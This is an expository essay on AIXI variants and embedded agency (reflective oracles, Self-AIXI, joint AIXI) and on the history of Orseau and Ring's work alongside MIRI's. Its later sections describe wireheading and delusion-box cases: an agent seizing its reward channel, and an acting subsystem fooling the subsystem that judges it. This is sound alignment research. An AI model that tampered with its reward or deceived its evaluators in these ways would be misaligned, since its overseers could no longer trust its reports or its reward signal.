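Leike and colleagues supplied a proof that the 2015 paper had omitted. They showed first that the mixture over all oracle programs is an oracle program, and then that every environment in the class has an optimal policy that an oracle program can carry out. A world containing several such Bayesian agents is therefore one of each agent's hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. This restores the guarantees about prediction and about the value of the agent's own policy.

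They also showed that one of these oracles is limit-computable. Their algorithm builds a table of answers in stages, and at stage $k$ the table covers the first $k$ questions, with each answer probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The algorithm runs the programs those questions are about for $k$ steps and checks whether any answer breaks the rules. If no extension of the table passes, it backtracks. Each part of the table eventually stops changing, though nobody can tell when it has. A computer could therefore approximate reflective AIXI in this way, which Leike and Hutter's theorem rules out for exact AIXI.

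An agent may not explore even if its prior has a grain of truth, meaning that the true world is among its hypotheses. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever and wins two rounds in three. The second always shows heads and wins one in three. Either could win every round by predicting the other. But with a badly chosen prior, each can believe that any deviation leads to zero reward forever, so neither deviates.

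Their remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. The two-lever agent that counts only its next reward pulls the left lever forever. A Thompson sampler with the same beliefs would draw the 5-bit program one time in five, pull the right lever and learn its reward. If all players in a computable game use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1, even if they start without knowing that other players exist.

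The 2016 paper also claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applied to plain Bayesian players in a known repeated game, but it had not constructed the class of strategies needed to prove this. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues constructed one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). One strategy in the class dominates all the others, so it can represent a player's uncertainty about its opponent. They also corrected the claim that every player must know the others are Bayesian.

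Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. In one of them, Foster and Young add a small random number to each player's rewards, so two actions are almost never exactly equal in value. Rational players then stop randomising and become either exploitable or unpredictable to each other. The oracle class avoids this result because the oracle supplies outputs for programs that never stop, which influences the players' beliefs enough to make two values exactly equal. This is mathematically legitimate, but it makes the equilibrium depend on the oracle's ability to create exact ties.

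It also depends on all the players sharing one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but more reasonable for members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### Self-AIXI: predicting actions instead of planning them

AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every future step. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced this assumption with a forecast. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it updates by watching its own actions. It then chooses

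$$\pi_S(h) := \arg\max_{a}\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ now and acting afterwards as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent plans one step ahead and predicts the rest.

The motivation for Self-AIXI was efficiency. AIXI repeats its whole search at every step, while programs such as MuZero, a game-playing system, train a policy to predict what their search would choose. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

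The argument that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI starts from the agent learning to predict its own actions. As its predictor $\zeta$ improves, the agent's next choice gains less and less over following $\zeta$. If no single change of action gains more than a small amount $\beta$, the whole policy should be nearly optimal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total loss can be about $100\beta$ in the best case.

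One of the proof's two conditions is that the agent's own policy must be among the policies it considers. This is the grain of truth problem applied to the agent itself. Catt and colleagues left the choice of policy class to future work. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to define a class that contains a version of Self-AIXI.

The second condition, which Catt and colleagues call being sensible off-policy, is harder to satisfy. The shortfall is the difference between the best achievable value and the value the agent forecasts for itself. On average, no available action may lead to a shortfall more than $1+\alpha$ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes. At a discount factor of 0.99, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.01. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic cases.

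Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives a simple case where it fails. An agent on an island can stay or jump into the water, where it can swim to a better island or sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the better island 1 and sinking 0. AIXI jumps, because it plans to swim. If Self-AIXI gives a probability of 0.4 to its swimming after a jump, it values the jump at 0.4 and stays. It would in fact swim if it jumped, because swimming would then be the better choice, but it never jumps and so never gets evidence of this. Its shortfall is about 0.5 if it stays and 0.6 if it jumps, a ratio of 1.2.

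Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". In this example, the condition does require the agent to know roughly how it would behave in water it has never entered.

Kim and Lee suggest removing the condition by giving Self-AIXI the same random exploration as their own agent. Self-AIXI will then eventually jump, and they prove that its value comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. But the same randomness could make it sink. With two actions and a 10% exploration rate, the agent would choose the wrong one in 5% of steps, including those in the water.

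### When one distribution predicts both actions and percepts

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about itself and its environment. A more direct way to put AIXI in its world is to apply Solomonoff's method to the whole record of actions and percepts, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots$, so that the same laws have to account for both. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter examined this approach, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*.

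AIXI's own mixture, $\xi^{AI}$, treats actions as inputs and judges a hypothesis only by the percepts it predicts. In joint AIXI, the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$ also depends on how well it predicted the actions:

$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h a_t) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h a_t)}{\xi_U(h a_t)}\;\nu_i(e_t \mid h a_t).$$

Here $\xi_U$ is Solomonoff's mixture over the whole record, and $\xi^U$ is the forecast of percepts that joint AIXI derives from it.

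Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the first, every action gives a reward of 1 and the agent pulls the left lever nine times in ten. In the second, every action gives a reward of 0 and the agent pulls the left lever one time in ten. AIXI values both levers at 0.5. Joint AIXI values the left lever at 0.9 and the right at 0.1, because pulling left is evidence that the agent is in the first world. Decision theorists call this evidential reasoning, in which an agent values an action by the reward it would expect if it learned it had taken that action. This looks foolish here, but it is useful when the other player in a game is a copy of the agent.

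Joint AIXI has trouble learning because its actions come from a calculation more powerful than any of its hypotheses. No hypothesis is therefore true of the whole record of actions and percepts, even if one is true of the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

**A world that copies the agent's action.** Their test environment is about as simple as an environment can be. The action is 0 or 1, and the reward equals the action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct rewards tends to zero:

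$$\xi^U(a_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \to 0.$$

The notation means the probability of receiving the rewards $a_{1:t}$ in response to the actions $a_{1:t}$. The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. For some of these sequences, Solomonoff's mixture infinitely often gives the repeated bit a probability that is at least a fixed amount below 1. Each time this happens, the running probability is multiplied by that smaller number. At 0.9 per step, a hundred such steps would reduce it to about 0.00003. The sequence of actions cannot be computable, because then the mixture would learn to predict the whole record.

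$\xi^U$ therefore does not dominate AIXI's mixture. The copying environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses. If its description takes 10 bits, AIXI's mixture always gives the correct rewards a probability of at least about 1/1024, while the probability joint AIXI gives them eventually falls below any fixed fraction of that bound. So joint AIXI lacks the inequality that AIXI's convergence proofs start from. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate $\xi^U$ either, because learning from one's own actions should sometimes improve prediction.

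Wyeth and Hutter prove that with Solomonoff's normalisation, which removes the missing probability, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the true next percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment in the class. This holds whatever the actions, as long as the interaction continues forever. First, they show that if a program can approximate a deterministic environment from below, a program can also compute it exactly, by raising its estimates until one percept's probability passes 1/2, which rules out the others. Second, they use another theorem from the 2011 paper, which says that the normalised mixture learns any positions in a sequence that follow a computable rule, even if an adversary fills in the others.

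Together, the two results imply that the mixture fails by leaving probability unassigned. On the troublesome sequences, the normalised forecast converges to the right reward, so the wrong reward's share must go to zero. At a bad step, the mixture might give 0.7 to the right reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, leaving 0.29 unassigned. Normalising would then raise the right reward's probability to about 0.99. So Joint AIXI doesn't come to expect the wrong reward in the copying world. If missing probability is read as death, it repeatedly suspects that it is about to die.

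Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result with normalisation is unlikely to extend to random environments, though the question is open. They also mention another mixture, which combines the percept forecasts of all the joint hypotheses but updates its weights only on percepts. It dominates both $\xi^U$ and AIXI's own mixture, because AIXI's mixture, paired with any policy that a program can approximate from below, is one of the joint hypotheses.

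In the negative theorems, an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own and may never produce the harmful sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave badly in reasonable environments. The results therefore partly confirm the expected failure of joint prediction. AIXI's proof no longer works, and a simple counterexample shows why, but nobody has exhibited a joint AIXI that behaves badly when it chooses its own actions.

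### Which complaints about AIXI hold up?

The loss of dominance that Wyeth and Hutter proved for joint prediction does not occur when the agent has a reflective oracle. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI makes joint predictions over all oracle programs and, like Self-AIXI, plans one step ahead. He shows that its joint mixture equals the product of separate mixtures for agent and environment, up to a constant factor. This is because oracle programs output the probability of the next symbol directly, so a program for actions and a program for percepts can be combined into one joint program, and a joint program can be split into the two.

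Their worry that AIXI cannot foresee damage to its own choices is justified. Wyeth uses an example suggested by Samuel Alexander, a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer. Suppose a safe room gives a reward of 0.5, and a radioactive room gives 1 if the robot acts correctly and 0 if a flipped bit changes its action, which happens 60% of the time. AIXI plans to act correctly, so it values the radioactive room at 1 and keeps going back. An agent that predicts its own actions learns that it acts correctly there only 40% of the time, so it values the room at 0.4 and stays out.

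In Soares's example, a box destroys its prizes when the agent's computer gets hot. Wyeth considers this a weaker objection, because an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs would learn from experience what happens when it runs heavy ones. In Wyeth's stronger version, the heat corrupts the agent's decisions, which makes the problem the same as in the radiation case.

In MIRI's five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows its own choice must condition on an event of probability zero. Self-reflective AIXI never gives a finite history probability zero, so it can always compute the conditional probability. But Wyeth leaves open what happens when experience drives an action's probability very close to zero. In that case, an average over rare, damaged versions of the agent could still mislead it.

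An agent that forecasts its own actions may distrust itself, as on the island. Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent is nearly optimal if it is nearly certain it will keep choosing by the same rule. He later marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### Universes that contain the agent

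*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) developed joint prediction into a theory of many agents. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including how the agent itself behaves and learns. Reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among these hypotheses, so the agent's predictions converge to the truth even while the other agents are still learning.

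Their main interest is what an agent can infer about others from its own behaviour. Take the twin prisoner's dilemma with the earlier rewards: 0.6 each if both cooperate, 0.2 each if both defect, and 1 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. An embedded agent that gives probability $p$ to the other player choosing as it does expects $0.6p$ from cooperating and

$$0.2p + (1-p) = 1 - 0.8p$$

from defecting. It cooperates when $p$ is above about 0.71.

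Meulemans and colleagues argue that this expectation follows from Occam's razor. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits and "make a copy" takes 20, the prior probability that a second agent is a copy is about one in a million. That is far higher than the probability of any particular unrelated program of the same length, but much lower than the probability of all such programs together. The agent would therefore need evidence of similarity before it cooperated, such as a run of matching moves or knowledge that both programs came from the same source.

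They also prove that their agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds as well as it can given its own beliefs about the universe. This guarantee is limited because those beliefs can be wrong. For example, twins who each believe that cooperation would be met with defection have no reason to cooperate, and if they never try it, they may never correct the belief.

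### What stays outside the world

None of these agents is embedded as deeply as the one in Orseau and Ring's 2012 equation. For each model, the table lists what the world can do to the agent and what stays protected.

| Agent | What the world can do | What the world still can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective AIXI | Contain the agent's equals and predict its choices | Code, memory and computation |
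| Self-AIXI | Nothing more than in AIXI's case: the agent is only unsure of its own policy | Code, memory and computation |
| Joint AIXI | Follow laws that also cover the agent's actions | Code, memory and computation |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Change the action the agent meant to take | Memory and computation |
| Meulemans and colleagues' agent | Contain the agent's equals, and follow laws that also cover how the agent behaves and learns | Memory and computation |

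Reflective AIXI keeps one of the changes from the first 2011 paper, in that the world can know the agent's program, but the agent can't rewrite that program. Corrupted actions are closer to the second 2011 paper, where the environment writes the agent's code. A rewritten program matters to self-reflective AIXI only through the actions that follow, which it can learn to predict.

All five agents rely on an intact history, an assumption Orseau and Ring dropped in their memory paper. In each theorem the agent updates its beliefs on $h$, so if the environment replaced $h$ with a consistent forgery, the agent would reason correctly from false premises.

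The other restored assumption is unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as the serious limitation of reflective AIXI. They otherwise call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness, but it is unclear how an agent with unlimited computing power would treat recursive self-improvement. Wyeth now doubts that the theory of AIXI can address limited computation directly, because an agent that can compute anything has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad.

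## Why did the two groups engage so little?

The two groups had some contact in most years up to 2016, though Ring took almost no part in it. After 2016, the common view that they worked on one problem while taking little notice of each other is roughly right. Little work from those years discussed the two together before Wyeth and Hutter's 2025 paper on embeddedness, which considers Orseau and Ring's equation next to MIRI's complaints about AIXI.

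### Contact before 2017

People around MIRI heard about the 2011 papers within weeks. That year's AGI conference was held on Google's campus, close to the headquarters of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. A report on the conference appeared on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, and readers linked to both prize-winning papers and to a summary on Orseau's blog.

LessWrong's wiki also has entries on the two thought experiments, the Delusion Box and the Simpleton Gambit. Both were last edited in September 2020, but the Simpleton Gambit entry also appears on LessWrong's old wiki, so they were probably written earlier. The entries show that forum readers knew the ideas, but not whether MIRI's researchers used them.

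In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed Orseau for MIRI's website. Half of his questions were about Orseau's papers with Ring. Muehlhauser shared Orseau and Ring's objection to the usual separation of agent and environment, which he called "naive Cartesian dualism". Orseau also answered two criticisms of the space-time model.

Some people thought the model was so general that it no longer captured what makes something an agent. Orseau replied that the ordinary framework is just as permissive, because it counts a stone as an agent that ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value. An AGI might also copy itself and spread over many computers and robots, and then nobody could pick out one thing as the agent.

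Other people thought the model was too hard to work with. Orseau said that he and Ring had wanted a framework closer to the real world, not easy theorems: "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". He thought the framework mattered a great deal for research on AGI and probably very little for applied machine learning.

He warned that obscuring an agent's memory only delays an attacker. He also wanted any long-lived AGI to have a simple design with a proof of some important property. Without one, he didn't see how anyone could be confident it would work for more than a few days.

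Muehlhauser's last question was about Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which was close to MIRI's own work that year. Orseau liked the design but doubted that the machine could find its proofs, because it has to search for a proof of each of many possible improvements. His rough guess was that this would raise the computation needed from exponential to double-exponential.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft of the same year concerned a different difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, which a longer search wouldn't remove.

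Orseau suggested replacing general proofs with simulations of the future up to some horizon. This would get around the Löbian obstacle, because the agent would observe its simulated successor instead of trusting the successor's proofs. It would also expose the procrastinating agent, whose button would still be unpressed when the simulation ended. But the simulated successor would be running simulations too, so the check would finish only if the horizon were a fixed date. If the horizon moved forward with the agent, each simulation would need another one that reached a step further. Orseau said the result would look much like an approximation of AIXI. The interview ended soon afterwards.

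In September 2014, *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) brought the work to a much larger audience in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine. Muehlhauser and Hibbard argued that AIXI-like models could reveal hazards before anyone had built the systems. Testing and formal verification, by contrast, apply only to particular systems that already exist.

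Muehlhauser and Hibbard compared this to Richard Feynman's 1959 observation that physics would allow someone to write an encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area.

Their main example was the delusion box. They also reported that a simple random agent can beat the best deterministic one when the world can alter an agent's memory. They cited the space-time paper for removing the boundary between agent and environment.

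Muehlhauser and Hibbard claimed that the results they described don't depend on infinite computation. This is true of the memory result, whose proof applies to any deterministic agent. They overstated the delusion box result when they wrote that Ring and Orseau "showed" that some types of agents resist it, since the 2011 argument covers only a knowledge-seeker that already knows its environment.

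MIRI's closest engagement with the 2012 equation came out the same summer. It was Fallenstein and Soares's paper on self-reference, published in the proceedings of the AGI conference held in Quebec City from 1 to 4 August 2014. Orseau co-edited the proceedings with Goertzel and Javier Snaider. He could hardly have missed a paper with "space-time embedded intelligence" in its title, though he may not have discussed it with Fallenstein and Soares. They say in their introduction that a self-improving AGI might spread over many computers until no single entity plays the agent's role. Orseau had made the same point a year earlier in his interview with Muehlhauser, which may well have influenced them.

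In 2016 the two lines of research came closer still, mostly through Hutter's group in Canberra. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter wrote a paper on self-modification that grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local workshops that MIRI sponsored. They thanked Orseau for reading drafts and cited three of his papers with Ring, along with MIRI's work on value learning and corrigibility (an agent's willingness to let people correct it).

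Jan Leike, a doctoral student in the same group, solved the grain of truth problem in a paper with Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI. The conference that accepted it also accepted his paper with Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter on Thompson sampling, the method that players in the grain of truth paper use to explore. That year Orseau also published *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of MIRI's corrigibility paper.

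So Orseau, at least, was within one co-author of MIRI's researchers.

### Who cited whom?

The table shows which parts of Orseau and Ring's work are cited in four publications connected with MIRI, including the one that came out of the workshop.

| Publication | Self-modification paper | Delusion paper | Memory paper | Space-time paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
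| Soares, 2015 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Embedded Agency*, 2019 | No | No | No | Yes |

Everybody cites the space-time paper. Only Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite the memory paper, and neither of them worked on MIRI's theory of embedded agents.

Demski and Garrabrant were more aware of Orseau's work than the last row suggests. In *Embedded Agency*, they credit the idea of wireheading to Bostrom (2014) and to Amodei and colleagues (2016), who wrote years after the delusion box. But they also discuss *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which Orseau wrote with Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Hutter and Legg, and they call its main point important.

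In standard reinforcement learning, an agent's reward for being in a state comes from that same state, so a corrupted state can give a falsely high reward and the agent gets no feedback that contradicts it. In what the 2017 paper calls decoupled reinforcement learning, feedback about a state can come from other states. For example, suppose a parcel sorter works in a room with a broken camera that always reports perfect sorting. With standard feedback, the sorter gets information only from that camera. If feedback is decoupled, inspectors elsewhere can also tell it about the room, and it can notice that the camera is wrong.

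The clearest citations in the other direction come from Hutter's collaborators, in Everitt et al. (2016) and Wyeth and Hutter (2025). How much Orseau himself drew on MIRI after 2016 is harder to judge.

### What explains the gap?

Timing explains the lack of engagement better than any difference of opinion. Orseau and Ring's four papers appeared in 2011 and 2012. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft on tiling agents appeared in 2013, and most of MIRI's work on embedded agents came after it. By the time MIRI had researchers publishing on the problem, Orseau and Ring had stopped publishing on it together. This explanation doesn't assume that either group ignored the other, but it is an inference from the dates, and neither group has given it as a reason.

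Ring's career fits this explanation. His main subject was continual learning, and his papers with Orseau were a departure from it. He wrote his dissertation on continual learning in 1994 and never stopped working on it, although people sometimes say that he left his work with Orseau to pursue it. Only four of the thirteen papers he listed for 2011 and 2012 were with Orseau. By 2016 he was running Cogitai, a startup he had co-founded to work on continual learning.

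Orseau's move to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is a weaker explanation. He kept writing about safety there, with papers on interruption and corrupted rewards and later one on telling agents from devices. But he mostly stopped working on the question of agents computed by their environment.

A second explanation is that the two groups had different aims, which both have described. Orseau and Ring's abstract presents the 2012 equation as a measure of intelligence, and Orseau described the problem in the interview as finding the best initial setting of the bits in a block of memory. MIRI wanted to know how an agent inside the world should think. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection as the parts of a reliable agent design. *Embedded Agency* reorganises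 that agenda, and Demski and Garrabrant describe their motive as curiosity about a central mystery, closer to science than to engineering.

Both groups' aims are documented, but it is an inference that the difference in aims kept them apart. The inference fits the citations to the space-time paper well. Soares, and later Demski and Garrabrant, mention the equation, say that it describes the designer's problem, and move on to the agent's problem, where they had little further use for it. The difference in aims doesn't explain why they passed over the memory paper, in which Orseau and Ring ask what an agent should believe from the inside.

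The groups' different mathematics is a weaker explanation. Orseau and Ring worked with Solomonoff's prior and sums over futures, while MIRI worked largely with provability. Orseau's doubts about automated proof search suggest that he wouldn't have chosen MIRI's tools. But Fallenstein and Soares treated formal logic only as a starting point and expected similar problems in systems that don't use proofs. MIRI's researchers could also use the mathematics of universal AI, since Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor developed a version of AIXI in 2015.

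At first, both groups published at the AGI conferences, with MIRI sending papers in 2014 and 2015. Publishing in different places became a barrier only later. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant cite at least ten LessWrong posts and only a handful of papers from the AGI conferences, so a researcher who followed conference proceedings would have missed much of the discussion behind it.

MIRI's secrecy came too late to explain most of the lack of engagement. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. But it had published the embedded agency essays that autumn, and the paper followed in 2019, so the policy didn't hide the work that overlapped most with Orseau and Ring's. The policy may have prevented some later contact, but nobody outside MIRI can say how much.

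### What the separation cost

The two groups duplicated some work. Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel before Ring and Orseau made a similar argument with the delusion box. The duplication did little harm, because Ring and Orseau extended the argument to other kinds of agent and worked out when each would use the box.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, is a less obvious case. Three years later, Orseau and Ring considered worlds that can falsify an agent's memories, and defined the best agent as the policy with the highest value at the start of its life. The two rules are nearly the same, because under both, the agent's reactions to later observations are set in advance.

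Demski and Garrabrant object that choosing in advance how to react to every possible observation gives the agent's earliest and least capable self far too much to do. With two actions and ten possible observations, the agent must choose among $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rules for reacting instead of two actions. With twenty observations, there are about a million rules.

Orseau and Ring's memory paper would have given MIRI a setting in which the updateless choice is clearly right. In its example, the agent's later selves can't tell which step they are at, so the agent does best by fixing a randomised rule at the start. The discussion on LessWrong would have given Orseau and Ring an argument for the definition they found so uninformative, because that definition is the rule an agent would want to commit to in advance.

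The clearest overlooked result is in *Embedded Agency*, where Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with two subsystems. One tries to have accurate beliefs, and the other acts on the world and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable, it may find it easier to fool the believing one than to do its job. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a design shouldn't depend on its subsystems being about equally powerful.

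This is a delusion box inside the agent. The acting part corresponds to Ring and Orseau's reward-driven agent, and the false report corresponds to its fake reward.

Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, which makes the problem worse. If the designer measures the believing part's accuracy by its predictions, it also gains from the deception, so the acting part wouldn't need to overpower it. Making the two parts equally capable wouldn't help. A believing part that sought knowledge would have much less reason to cooperate, because a fake report teaches it nothing. Demski and Garrabrant could have drawn a recommendation about how to score the believing part from a paper that their own director had publicised five years before. (They do say that treating subsystems as agents with goals of their own is unrealistic, so this would have been a refinement of a toy example.)

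The lack of engagement was not a large loss. Each group would probably have proved much the same theorems with more contact, but informal discussion would have helped them notice when two problems were the same.

### Have the lines joined since 2025?

The two groups have connected mostly through Hutter. Wyeth, who works with him, published *Unbounded Embedded Agency* on the Alignment Forum, which many of MIRI's readers follow, after a year and a half of work supported by the Long-Term Future Fund. Wyeth calls himself an AIXI enthusiast and works on the problems MIRI raised. He once thought he could solve them by having AIXI predict its own actions along with everything else. After he and Hutter studied the convergence failures this caused, he wrote that "it seems MIRI had a point about this one".

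He also thinks MIRI asks for a great deal, because a rigorous theory of embedded agency would have to cover agents with limited computing power and would therefore amount to a theory of how to design a superintelligence.

Orseau and Ring's research is less fully part of this work. Wyeth and Hutter doubted that the 2012 equation was a useful theory. In an essay of his own, Wyeth attributes to MIRI the complaint that AIXI can't reason about an environment that changes AIXI's source code, though Ring and Orseau had written equations for such an environment in 2011.

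Some of Orseau and Ring's ideas have reappeared anyway. One of Wyeth and Hutter's agents, "hardened AIXI", recalculates at every step which actions it chose, so that if a different action was carried out, it can attribute the change to the environment. Orseau and Ring's agent in the memory paper does the same recalculation to check whether someone has forged its record of the past.

Wyeth's discussion of limited computation most resembles Orseau and Ring's work. Citing Russell's view of the AI problem, he writes that a complete solution must be something like "an optimal program for your physical machine". Orseau and Ring also started from Russell's definition, and their 2012 equation describes much the same thing.
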